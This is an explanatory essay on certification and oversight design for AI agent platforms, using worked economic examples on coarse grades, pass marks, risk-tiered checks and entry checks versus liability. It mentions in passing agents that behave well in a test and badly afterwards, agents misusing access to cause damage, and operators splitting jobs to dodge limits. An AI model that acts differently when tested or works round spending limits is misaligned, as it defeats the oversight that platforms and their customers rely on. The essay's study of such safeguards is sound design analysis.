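Where certification is voluntary, coarser grades can give buyers more information by attracting more applicants, as *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and certification costs each applicant 0.4. With exact grades, only agents above 0.8 apply. An agent of quality 0.6 would sell for 0.6 with a certificate, leaving 0.2 after the cost, but it can earn 0.4 without one. Now suppose the certifier gives exact grades only above 0.8 and a simple pass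 from 0.4 to 0.8. Agents with a pass earn 0.6 and those without a certificate earn 0.2. The difference just covers the cost of certification, so agents between 0.4 and 0.8 apply too.

| Grades | Applicants in 100 | Total spent on certification | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Exact | 20 | 8 | 0.043 |
| Pass above 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 0.021 |
| Honours | 60 | 24 | 0.011 |

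Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels had exact or many-level grades, while all 5 mandatory labels did. However, they looked for the scheme that best informs buyers, and in this example honours grading uses up three times as much as exact grading. It is worthwhile only if it improves buyers' decisions enough to make up for the difference.

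Raising the pass mark can reduce that cost. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner could reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard. In the example above, raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts spending from 20 to 12 because fewer agents apply. Buyers' error rises to 0.031, which is still lower than with exact grades.

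Who pays for certification also matters. When sellers pay, buyers learn something even from a missing certificate, whereas an inspection that buyers pay for is informative only when it takes place (Stahl and Strausz, 2017). Seller certification therefore reveals more, but every good seller has to pay for it, while buyers can limit themselves to occasional inspections, as in a random audit.

### Strict checks where the stakes are high

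A platform can also use stricter checks for jobs where a dishonest agent could do more harm. Suppose it handles 1,000 small jobs and 10 large ones, and 5 per cent of the applicants for each kind are dishonest. A dishonest agent does 10 units of damage on a small job and 10,000 on a large one. A light check costs 1 unit and stops half of the dishonest agents, while a strict check costs 20 units and stops 95 per cent.

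| Rule | Cost of checks | Remaining damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Light check on every job | 1,010 | 2,750 | 3,760 |
| Strict check on every job | 20,200 | 275 | 20,475 |
| Strict check on large jobs only | 200 | 750 | 950 |

Even the light check isn't worth doing on a small job, because it costs 1 and prevents only 0.25 in expected damage. Strictly checking only the large jobs prevents most of the damage at about a hundredth of the cost of checking every job.

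*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which spending limits rise as agents pass more demanding certification. Such a system fails if an operator can split one large job into many small ones, or run the same faulty agent on thousands of small jobs at once. The platform therefore has to limit each operator's total exposure as well as the size of each job.

An expensive check can be worthwhile even when dangerous agents are extremely rare, if the damage they could do is large enough. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 would use its access to cause damage of 10 million, an expected loss of 1,000 per agent. A check costs 500 per agent, catches 90 per cent of dangerous agents, and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest agents, each of which would have created 1,000 of value. The check prevents 900 of expected damage per agent and costs 510 including the wrongful refusals,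 for a net gain of 390. If each dangerous agent could do only 10,000 of damage, the same check would prevent 0.9 of expected damage per agent, for a net loss of about 509.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that are hard to know. If only 1 agent in 20,000 is dangerous, the check costs 60 more per agent than it saves. A permission cap that halved the possible damage would have the same effect, so a platform should see what it can limit before it pays for the check.

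### Check first or punish later?

People who favour entry checks can point out that penalties work only on operators who expect to pay them. An operator may have no money, use a false name, or not know that its agent is careless. Software also spreads quickly, so a bad agent may harm hundreds of customers before the first one complains. A central tester may understand the risk better than any customer, and can examine an agent once on behalf of all of them. If the harm is permanent, a penalty comes too late for the victims.

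Using limits and penalties has the advantage that they depend on what an agent does, so nobody has to guess its type. An agent can behave well in a test and badly afterwards, but spending limits and fines still apply. Every honest agent has to pay for an entry check, whereas nobody pays a fine if it deters cheating. Newcomers can start work without an expensive certificate, and no certifier gains the power to shut them out. In the purchasing example, giving every agent the same permission cap did nearly as well as perfect identification.

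Which side is right depends mostly on the particular market. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares rules set beforehand with liability afterwards on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether culprits can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. It concludes that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. By the same reasoning, penalties should work for an agent that books hotels for an established company, but an anonymous agent needs a check before it gets access to a hospital's records.

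The two approaches can also offset each other's weaknesses. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulators know too little about each party's risk, and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. An agent platform could take a modest deposit from every operator and require a strict check only for jobs that could do more damage than the deposit and the operator's assets would cover.
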